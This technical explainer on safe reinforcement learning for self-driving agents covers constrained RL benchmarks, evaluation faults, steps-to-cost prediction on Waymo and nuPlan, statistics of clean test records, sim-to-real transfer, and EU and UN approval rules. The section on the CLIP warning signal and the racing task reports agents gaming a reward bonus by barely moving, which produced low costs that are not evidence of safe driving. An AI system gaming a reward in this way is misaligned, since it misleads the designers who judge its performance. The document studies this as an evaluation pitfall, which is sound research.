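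Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter constraints. One added the remaining budget to the agent's observation, and another penalised actions according to their predicted worst outcomes. On the hazard task, the reward fell towards zero while the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. On two simulated running and hopping robots with a speed limit, ordinary Lagrangian training with a lower budget brought the worst tenth within the original budget without losing the reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a method can control the worst episodes only where the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. The blocked lane is probably more like the hazard task, because the car has to pass the danger to make progress.

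### Four combinations of training and evaluation

The results from Eckel and colleagues include all four combinations of safe or unsafe training with safe or unsafe evaluation. The table covers the two easiest levels of Circle2D, with a budget of 5 and episodes of 50 steps. The training figure is the cost rate multiplied by 50, and the evaluation figure is the mean cost over 100 episodes. Both are averages over three training runs.

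| | Within budget at evaluation | Over budget at evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| **Within budget in training** | WCSAC: 3.5, then 0.33 | CPO: 4.5, then 19.58 |
| **Over budget in training** | Lagrangian SAC: 10, then 3.32 | Lagrangian TRPO: 12, then 9.39 |

An agent can be safe both during training and at evaluation by doing very little. WCSAC, for example, quickly settled on a cautious position well short of the best safe one, like a car that waits behind the broken-down vehicle.

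Learning by trial and error ordinarily produces unsafe training followed by safe evaluation, because the early policies that caused most of the harm have since been replaced. The cost peak in MetaDrive's benchmark is an example. If the agent is unsafe in both periods, it has usually failed to find a way to meet its constraint. Eckel and colleagues observe that Lagrangian methods tend to ignore a constraint that is hard to satisfy, as TRPO did when it went through the circle.

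Safe training followed by unsafe evaluation has several possible causes. One is that the training average covers many different policies. Suppose the multiplier oscillates, so that the agent alternates between a policy with an expected cost of 0 and one with an expected cost of 50. There are two ways to add up the violations over K episodes:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\;J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)$$

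With a budget of 25 and 100 episodes, the first sum is 0 because the cautious episodes cancel the dangerous ones, while the second sum is 1,250. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out that the second sum is never smaller than the first, so limiting the second sum gives a stronger guarantee.

In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) explain that earlier guarantees for Lagrangian-type algorithms limited only the first sum. Those guarantees apply to a mixture, which picks one of the training policies at random for each drive. Designers normally keep the last policy instead, which could be the one with a cost of 50. Müller and colleagues reduce the oscillation by shrinking the multiplier slightly at every update and rewarding some randomness in the agent's actions. They prove that the last policy then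 converges and that the second sum grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof covers only problems with finitely many states and actions.

The second sum still uses each policy's expected cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safe learning as keeping the expected cost of every policy the agent uses within the budget. The policy with ten disasters in 100 drives would meet that definition every time the agent used it.

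Test conditions can also differ from training conditions. The designer may have removed a shield or guardian that the agent relied on, or the test may contain new scenarios. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) notes that an agent training in a complex environment is unlikely to meet some states often enough, and proposes a second phase of learning that starts from states a search has marked as possibly unsafe.

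Exploration noise is an easily overlooked difference between training and testing. During training, the agent varies its steering and acceleration at random, while in testing it usually takes the average action. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* reports that ordinary Lagrangian PPO finished training on three MetaDrive settings with mean costs of 30, 40 and 41, but the same policies had mean costs of 81, 176 and 150 in testing. The traffic also changed from random to fixed, so removing the noise may not be the whole cause. Removing it could plausibly raise costs because a car pressed against an obstacle would repeat the same action until time ran out, whereas random steering might have freed it.

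### A warning signal from an image model

The same study shows how much a conclusion about safety can depend on the measure and the test. A collision cost appears only on contact, so the agent gets no direct warning of an approaching obstacle. The researchers asked whether CLIP, an existing model that scores how well a picture matches a sentence, could provide that warning.

VLM-Safe-RL adds CLIP's scores to Lagrangian PPO. Every fourth step in MetaDrive, CLIP compares an overhead picture of the car with four reassuring sentences and four alarming ones, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". The reassuring score adds a small bonus to the reward, weighted by how clearly the two groups of scores differ. The method averages the alarming score over each epoch of 20,000 steps and uses the average when updating the Lagrange multiplier. CLIP's scores don't change the collision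 cost, and the agent never receives the pictures.

Both methods trained for a million steps with a budget of 25. The easiest setting had maps of three blocks, while the hardest had maps of seven blocks and traffic three and a half times as dense. Episodes continued after collisions. Each trained policy then drove 50 test episodes. In the table, a severe episode is one with a cost above 100, and each cell gives the result without CLIP, then with it.

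| MetaDrive setting | Runs per method | Severe episodes | Episodes over budget | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% → 32.7% | 18.0% → 38.7% | 81 → 195 |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% → 28.0% | 32.8% → 36.0% | 176 → 130 |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% → 19.4% | 39.2% → 26.0% | 150 → 105 |

No method came near a mean cost of 25 in any setting. In the medium setting, the mean cost fell by a quarter, but the share of severe episodes rose slightly.

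The improvement on the hard setting appeared in nine of ten matched pairs of runs, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points. It also held when the sentences were reworded in two ways, which gave severe rates of 22.2% and 20.4%. Part of the improvement may come from cars that hardly drove. With CLIP, 28.6% of the test episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it. Leaving out those episodes halves the difference, with severe rates of about 27% with CLIP and 33% without. Chance also affects the results. A second set of agents trained with the same settings had a severe rate of 27.6% on the hard setting, compared with 19.4% for the first set.

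The bonus may have encouraged inactivity. CLIP's reassuring score hardly varied, and the weighting preserved most of it, so the agent received up to about 0.06 points at almost every step. A car can collect around 60 points by standing still until the time-out, but it stops collecting points if it arrives early. Rewarding a car for every step it spends in the free lane has the same flaw. The researchers did not test the bonus separately, and they have no explanation for the worse results on the easy setting, where the agents without CLIP did better in all three pairs.

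### Why the average removed the warning

The multiplier's update in VLM-Safe-RL follows the sign and size of

$$g = (\hat{J}_C - d) + 0.01\,(\bar{c} - 0.5)$$

where c̄ is the alarming score averaged over the epoch. Suppose a perfect alarm outputs 1 for the ten steps before each collision and 0 otherwise. A useless alarm outputs 1 for the ten steps after each collision. Both have the same average, so both have the same effect on the multiplier. Averaging discards the order of events, and a warning is useful only because it comes first. This would be true however good the image model was.

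The only remaining effect is a slight change in the budget. On a racing task, c̄ averaged 0.624, which tightened the budget from 25 to about 24.999. A larger weight would only move the budget further. The researchers also replayed the recorded updates from 189 training runs with the alarm term removed, and the multiplier never changed by more than 0.0004.

To preserve a warning, the designer has to supply it at each step, for example as a cost for near misses. CLIP's scores would not have helped much as that warning either, at least in the racing task. The researchers compared steps up to 40 steps before a contact with other contact-free steps. None of CLIP's scores was higher before a contact, and most were lower. The researchers did not run this comparison in MetaDrive.

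### Low cost from little movement

In the racing task, a car has 40 seconds to pass seven goals in order on a walled track with 200 barriers. Across 1,000 test episodes, none of the 20 policies completed a single stage of the route. Unconstrained PPO travelled furthest and had a mean cost of 342. The VLM-Safe-RL agents travelled less than half as far and had a mean cost of 16, which is within budget.

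Across six methods, average cost rose with average progress, with a correlation of 0.99, mostly because of two methods that drove much further than the others. The other four covered similar distances, but their costs differed by a factor of 2.5, so distance doesn't fully explain cost. But because none of the cars got far, the lower costs are not evidence of safer driving.

The training logs recorded a reward of 31.8 for the VLM-Safe-RL agents, nearly all of it from the CLIP bonus. Without the bonus, the finished policies earned 0.06. Designers who add bonuses to a reward should therefore also log the reward without them, along with the distance driven and the share of routes completed.

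### A checklist for evaluation

The study documents its own testing problems in unusual detail, and most of them could occur in any driving simulator.

| Fault | What happened | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Test scenarios inside the training pool | The program converted test scenarios 10,000–10,049 into scenarios 0–49, which belonged to the training pool | Log the scenario that each drive actually loads and compare it with the training list |
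| Traffic re-randomised at reset | The same scenario number produced the same map with different cars | Fix the traffic for tests and keep it random in training |
| Simulator state carried over | Each drive depended on the drives before it | Start a new simulator for every drive, then repeat a few drives and confirm identical results |
| Too few training runs | With three runs per method, the exact test could not give a p-value below 0.05 | Train more agents and calculate uncertainty from the runs, not the episodes |
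| Unmatched baseline | The comparison agents had different training settings and random seeds | Change only the component under test |
| Wrong policy file | One evaluation included an untrained policy, which raised a method's mean cost from 22 to 117 | Confirm that each file holds the trained policy |

The researchers corrected the second and third faults but could not correct the first. Under the earlier procedure, VLM-Safe-RL appeared to reduce severe episodes on the medium setting from 41.0% to 26.0%. Under the final procedure, the rate rose with VLM-Safe-RL, from 26.0% to 28.0%. The two comparisons also used different trained policies and numbers of drives, so the faults may not explain the whole reversal. Fixed traffic tests each map with only one arrangement of cars, but a designer can avoid this by fixing several arrangements per map.

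The choice of baseline reversed the result of the racing task. VLM-Safe-RL had severe episodes in 8.0% of drives, compared with 2.5% for a baseline with the same number of policy updates and the same starting multiplier, and 18.3% for one with different settings. If only the second baseline had been reported, VLM-Safe-RL would have appeared much safer. However, the matched baseline had only two runs, and the cars barely moved in either case.

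### Whether simulated crashes matter

Simulated crashes damage nothing, but Ray and colleagues wanted researchers to measure them because they expected some training to move into the real world. On this view, the total cost of training in simulation estimates the harm the same algorithm would cause if it trained on real roads. Müller and colleagues likewise consider their stricter sum most important where no simulator is available.

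The opposing view is that simulated crashes are useful as well as harmless, because an agent has to learn where danger begins. Eckel and colleagues argue that brief violations near the boundary of the unsafe area help the agent's critic locate that boundary, while long stretches deep inside the area add little. Ray and colleagues themselves observe that algorithms that don't store past drives have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Preventing those events can keep the agent from learning to avoid them, as with the robots that kept colliding once their safety filter was removed.

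Driving research since 2019 mostly supports this second view, because policies such as GIGAFLOW's learned entirely in simulation. But some teams have trained on real vehicles, with a human ready to take over, and for them safety during training is an immediate practical problem.

Alignment researchers have also debated what "safe exploration" should mean, and they distinguish two kinds of exploration. Within an episode, the policy may gather information that helps it complete the current drive, as when a car edges out to see past the broken-down vehicle. Across episodes, the learning algorithm makes the agent try actions, such as a random swerve, that may hurt the current drive but improve later ones. One side of the debate holds that safe-exploration research is about making the second kind less harmful, which matters most when an agent keeps learning while in use. This side objects to defining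 the goal as avoiding accidental mistakes, because it is unclear from whose point of view a mistake would be accidental. Judged by the training objective, for example, every failure on a new road would count as an accident.

The other side replies that the engineer's view is clear enough for current systems. The engineer wants a car to learn without a single collision, and can use human knowledge, through shields and takeovers, to achieve this. Some participants also doubt the distinction will last, since a system that learns continuously may have no separate episodes.

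For a driving agent trained in episodes, measuring safety separately during training and at evaluation helps show which harms will persist. Random swerves stop when learning stops, so the crashes they cause reveal little about the finished policy. A habit of edging out too far is part of the policy and will continue, so the designer has to look for it at evaluation. If an agent will learn only in simulation, frequent safety violations during training are worth investigating, but they don't justify rejecting a policy that then drives well on held-out scenarios. If it will keep learning on real roads, crashes during learning matter as much as any others.

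## Testing on new traffic, noisy sensors and real roads

Held-out scenarios usually come from the same source as the training scenarios, so a policy can do well on them and still fail in another city's traffic, with a noisy sensor or in a physical car. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tested constrained agents on new traffic and with noisy sensors, all within MetaDrive. It also gave some agents a warning of danger at every step, whereas averaging had removed the warning in the CLIP method.

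### Predicting how soon a violation will come

The warning comes from a steps-to-cost model, a small neural network that predicts how many steps remain before the car next collides or leaves the road. It learns from the agent's own drives:

1. After each drive, the program works backwards from the last step and labels every state with the number of steps until the next violation. Any number above 60 counts as 60, and so does a drive with no further violation.
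2. It sorts the labels into 30 bins of two steps each and stores them with their states.
3. The network learns to give each bin a probability, using only the state.
4. The agent receives these probabilities along with its usual observation, both in training and in testing.

If an untrained car hits the broken-down vehicle at decision 75, the state at decision 55 gets the label 20 and the state at decision 10 gets 60. After enough such drives, the network should predict a violation in about 20 steps whenever the car is 40 m from an obstacle at full speed and not yet steering.

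Lagrangian methods also use a cost critic to predict future cost, but only to update the policy. The steps-to-cost prediction is an input to the policy, so the agent can still use it after learning stops.

Many of the stored drives come from earlier, worse versions of the policy, so the model may overstate the danger. The model also takes an average of 52 milliseconds per prediction, which is about half the time available for each decision at ten decisions a second, though Keswani and Bhattacharyya consider this minimal.

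### Results on Waymo and nuPlan roads

Keswani and Bhattacharyya took 5,000 training scenarios and 1,000 separate validation scenarios from each of the Waymo and nuPlan datasets. The nuPlan scenarios all came from Boston. MetaDrive replayed them with other vehicles that reacted to the agent.

The study trained five constrained algorithms with and without the prediction, for 3.84 million steps with four random seeds. Four of them are CPO, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, TRPO with a PID-controlled multiplier, and P3O. The fifth, OnCRPO, raises reward when the agent is within its cost limit and lowers cost when it is not.

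Each step in collision or off the road added a cost of 2, so an average cost of 2 means about one unsafe step per drive. Each cell gives the result without the prediction, then with it.

| Algorithm | Waymo cost | Waymo success | nuPlan cost | nuPlan success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
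| TRPO, PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

On Waymo roads, the prediction lowered cost for four algorithms and raised success for four. The nuPlan results were much more mixed. Lagrangian PPO became safer but arrived less often, TRPO arrived more often but its cost doubled, and OnCRPO got worse on both measures. Only P3O improved on both measures in both datasets.

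CPO became more cautious when given the prediction. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that its small policy updates combine badly with the warnings in complex traffic. Overstated warnings from old drives could also make it more cautious.

The study reports many of these differences as statistically significant, but its tests compare results scenario by scenario. The tests show that these particular trained agents differ. They are weaker evidence that retraining would produce the same ranking, because each method was trained only four times.

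Lagrangian PPO with the prediction reached its destination in 90% of Waymo scenarios but left the road in 14%, so some successful drives must have been unsafe. When the simulator replayed the human drivers' routes, the average cost was 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on nuPlan. The lowest cost for any trained agent was 1.15 on each dataset, about 7 times the human cost on Waymo and 16 times on nuPlan.

### Training on one dataset and testing on the other

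Keswani and Bhattacharyya then tested each agent, without further training, on the dataset it had not trained on. The table averages the results over all ten agents (five algorithms, each with and without the prediction).

| Tested on | Trained on | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Waymo | 84.7% | 1.69 |
| Waymo | nuPlan | 72.1% | 3.44 |
| nuPlan | nuPlan | 74.7% | 2.60 |
| nuPlan | Waymo | 68.0% | 3.25 |

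Agents transferred better from Waymo to nuPlan than from nuPlan to Waymo. On Waymo traffic, agents trained on nuPlan had a success rate 12.6 percentage points lower than agents trained on Waymo, and their cost was twice as high. On nuPlan, agents trained on Waymo had a success rate only 6.7 points lower than agents trained there, and their cost was 25% higher. Eight of the ten Waymo-trained agents even left the road less often on nuPlan than their nuPlan-trained counterparts.

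Some results differ greatly from the averages. P3O with the prediction succeeded in 92% of Waymo scenarios after training on nuPlan, almost the same as after training on Waymo. On nuPlan scenarios, its success rate was 85% after training on nuPlan but 56% after training on Waymo. OnCRPO without the prediction reached its destination in 90% of Waymo scenarios after training on nuPlan, more often than after training on Waymo, but its cost was also higher, at 7.61 instead of 2.61.

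Keswani and Bhattacharyya attribute the asymmetry to the greater variety of the Waymo scenarios. These average 85 vehicles and 130 m of road, compared with 52 vehicles and 90 m in nuPlan, and they contain more intersections. This agrees with MetaDrive's finding that agents trained on more maps drive better on new ones. However, the nuPlan scenarios contain nearly twice as many pedestrians, and two datasets are too few to show which difference matters. Both tests used the same simulator, with the same physics and sensors, so they measure only transfer between kinds of traffic.

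The prediction did not reliably help agents transfer to a new dataset. It lowered cost in six of the ten cross-dataset comparisons and raised success in five. Keswani and Bhattacharyya recommend Lagrangian PPO with the prediction where safety matters most, because the prediction lowered that agent's cost in every test. But when the agent moved from nuPlan to Waymo, some of the reduction came from driving less. It covered 37% of the route on average, down from 73% without the prediction, and its success rate fell from 75% to 60%.

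### Noisy laser readings

To imitate a poor sensor, Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random errors, drawn from a bell curve, to the simulated laser readings of agents trained on Waymo, and tested the agents on 500 scenarios at each noise level. The readings run from 0 to 1 over a range of 50 m, so a noise level of 0.01 means typical errors of half a metre and a level of 0.1 means errors of 5 m.

CPO's cost rose from about 2 without noise to over 10 at fairly low noise levels. With the prediction, the cost stayed below 3 at every level tested. So an agent that stays within its cost limit with perfect readings can exceed that limit several times over when sensor noise is the only change.

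The study attributes the benefit to the agent's steadier actions. In a sample of 100 observations, the prediction greatly reduced the effect of noise on CPO's steering and acceleration at a noise level of 0.1, but made little difference at 0.01. The network computes the prediction from the same noisy readings, so the prediction contains no new information, but it may change less than the readings do.

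Real sensor faults are often harder to handle than independent errors, which partly cancel across 120 laser readings. Fog can shorten every reading at once, so the errors don't cancel, and dirt can hide the same part of the road for an entire drive. Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested only bell-curve noise and acknowledge that more realistic faults still need testing.

### What a clean test can show

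None of these agents came close to a clean record, but suppose one drove 1,000 independent scenarios without a crash. If its true crash rate per scenario is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For n = 1,000, the limit is 0.3%. The agent might never crash, but a rate of three crashes per 1,000 drives would also be consistent with the test. A single crash in the test would raise the limit to about 0.47%.

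A crash rate per scenario is easier to compare with human driving when converted to distance. At the Waymo average of 130.45 m per scenario, 1,000 scenarios cover about 130 km, so a crash rate of 0.3% means about one crash every 44 km.

A human driver in the United States has roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 km. The clean test cannot rule out a crash rate more than 11,000 times higher. The agent would need to drive 1.5 million km, or about 11.5 million Waymo scenarios, without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it crashes no more often than the human driver. The comparison is rough because police records omit many minor bumps, while a simulator counts every contact.

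The calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent and that the designer hasn't tuned the agent on them. Ten clips from the same junction on the same morning provide less evidence than ten from different places. If an agent crashes and the designer retrains it until it passes the same 1,000 scenarios, those scenarios have become training data, much like the test scenarios that overlapped with the training pool in the CLIP study.

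At the speed of GIGAFLOW's training run, simulating 1.5 million km of driving would take less than 15 minutes. But this would provide evidence only about driving in GIGAFLOW's traffic, and a detailed simulation or a physical car would take far longer to cover the same distance.

### Testing dangerous moments more often

Most of those kilometres are uneventful. A tester can save time by making dangerous situations more common than they are on the road, then correcting the result. The usual correction, importance sampling, gives each test drive x a weight:

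$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{crash in } x_i]\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

P is how likely the drive is in ordinary traffic, and Q is how likely the tester made it.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on the blocked-lane road once in 10,000 ordinary drives. The tester makes this happen in half of 1,000 test drives, and the agent crashes in 50 of them. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000 drives. Ordinary testing would take an average of 100,000 drives to produce one such crash.

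The correction can also make the estimate unstable. If the agent crashes once in a test drive without a cut-in, that crash has a weight of about 2 and makes the estimate roughly 200 times higher. Dangers that the tester never includes add nothing to the estimate. The estimate also depends on the assumed frequency of cut-ins in ordinary traffic. If they really happen once in 1,000 drives, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate.

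Adversarial methods such as CAT don't make this correction. CAT's crash rates measure how an agent handles adversarial traffic, so they don't estimate how often it would crash on real roads.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding traffic to create dangerous situations. They started from recordings of ordinary driving and report that their tests run faster without biasing the safety estimate. The background cars, like the agents they test, learn little from long stretches in which nothing happens. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, the team removed those stretches from the training data and kept moments that require a reaction, such as another driver running a red light.

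The researchers also tested a physical car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with virtual traffic. The method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient, which would reduce 1.5 million km of testing to between 15 and 1,500 km.

"Without bias" means that the estimates average out to the true crash rate in the traffic model. If the recordings contain no drivers who cut in front of driverless cars expecting the cars to brake, no weighting can add that behaviour.

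The earlier *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) trains a neural network to draw a boundary around all the dangerous situations, erring on the side of including harmless ones. Importance sampling then gives an upper limit on the crash probability instead of a direct estimate. This limit may overstate the risk, but that is usually better than understating it when a designer is deciding whether a car is safe enough.

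The most useful dangers to test also differ between cars. One may handle cut-ins well but fail to notice stopped vehicles, while another has the opposite weakness. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the test environment.

### From the simulator to a real car

Most reinforcement learning research on driving is never tested on a real car. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes this partly to vehicle dynamics, which it describes as infeasible to model fully and accurately.

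*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) describes a way to move a policy from CARLA to a real vehicle and separates two problems. The observation gap arises because the policy trained on a complete overhead picture from the simulator, while a real car has to construct that picture from sensors, which can't detect what is behind a parked lorry. The dynamics gap arises because the simulated and real cars differ in wheelbase, steering, tyre grip and control delay, so the same command moves them differently.

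Small differences between simulated and real dynamics can use up a safety margin. The simulated car on the blocked lane needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s. A real car whose brakes respond 0.2 seconds late needs 29 m. If a wet road also halves the braking force, the car needs 54 m, which is more than the 50 m range of MetaDrive's laser scanner.

*Sim2Real-AD* leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds a converter between it and the real car. The converter turns the car's observations into the form the policy was trained on in CARLA, then adapts the policy's commands to the car. The aim is to drive safely with little calibration and no reinforcement learning on the road.

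*Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment* reduces how much the policy depends on the car's dynamics. It gives the real car a path to follow instead of the policy's pedal and steering commands. The method keeps a virtual car and the real one aligned as they drive so that the real car stays on the intended path. This addresses the gap between simulated and real vehicle dynamics, but a policy that misjudges another driver can still choose a dangerous path.

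Teams that put learned policies into real vehicles have kept other safeguards, such as the human guardian in *From Learning to Mastery* and the separate safety layer in PlusAI's trucks. Testers need to log every takeover and rejected path to find out how much the policy contributes to a clean record on the road.

Measuring the gap between the simulator and the real road requires running the same tests in both. An engineer can send the same braking and steering commands to the simulated and real cars and compare their paths, then run the full policy through matching scenarios and compare its decisions. If the policy fails only on the real car, the first comparison helps show whether inaccurate simulated dynamics caused the failure.

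### What the rules ask of simulation evidence

European regulators already require comparisons of this kind. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union. It allows manufacturers to use simulation, especially for scenarios that are hard to stage physically, but approval may not rest on simulation alone. The approval authority must also conduct or witness physical tests. In one test, which closely resembles the blocked lane, a car ahead swerves aside and reveals a stationary vehicle.

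Manufacturers must also show that their simulation tools are credible. The table lists some of the main requirements, with examples of how an engineer might meet them for the blocked lane.

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Compare the simulation with physical tests | Brake from 20 m/s on a track and in the simulator, and compare stopping distances |
| Find the settings that affect results most | Vary tyre grip and brake delay, and record how the crash rate changes |
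| Estimate the uncertainty in the result | Use the plausible range of tyre grip to calculate a range of crash rates, and add a safety margin |
| Make random simulations repeatable | Store the random seed so that an assessor can rerun any drive exactly |
| Trace results to the software that produced them | Keep every simulator version used for approval evidence |

The regulation sets no single figure for how closely a simulation must match reality, so the manufacturer chooses a tolerance and has to justify it for the purpose of the test. This is reasonable, because an error of 1 m matters more in a car park than on an empty motorway, but it leaves much to the assessor's judgement. The assessor can also run physical tests to check the simulation.

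These requirements apply to simulation used as evidence for approval, not to training an agent in MetaDrive. But a manufacturer that wanted to use a 90% success rate in MetaDrive as evidence would first have to show that the simulator matches the relevant roads, sensors and vehicle. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking and left the rules on simulation credibility unchanged.

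In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved similar rules, the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that manufacturers must show that their virtual testing tools are credible and must combine simulation with track tests and real-world trials. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must also keep monitoring its safety after release, which can provide data from the millions of kilometres of driving that no approval test covers.

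The legal force of these rules varies by country. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that one version binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, while the other is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to adopt. The binding version can't take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the framework to take effect in about a month. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

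The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force as of May 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, the country's road safety regulator is instead updating voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods. The regulator is taking comments until July 2027.

Regulators may eventually write separate rules for learned policies. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group examine "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles every step from interpreting sensor data to choosing a manoeuvre. Japan's concerns include that such a system's behaviour is hard to reproduce and that it is hard to find out why it crashed.
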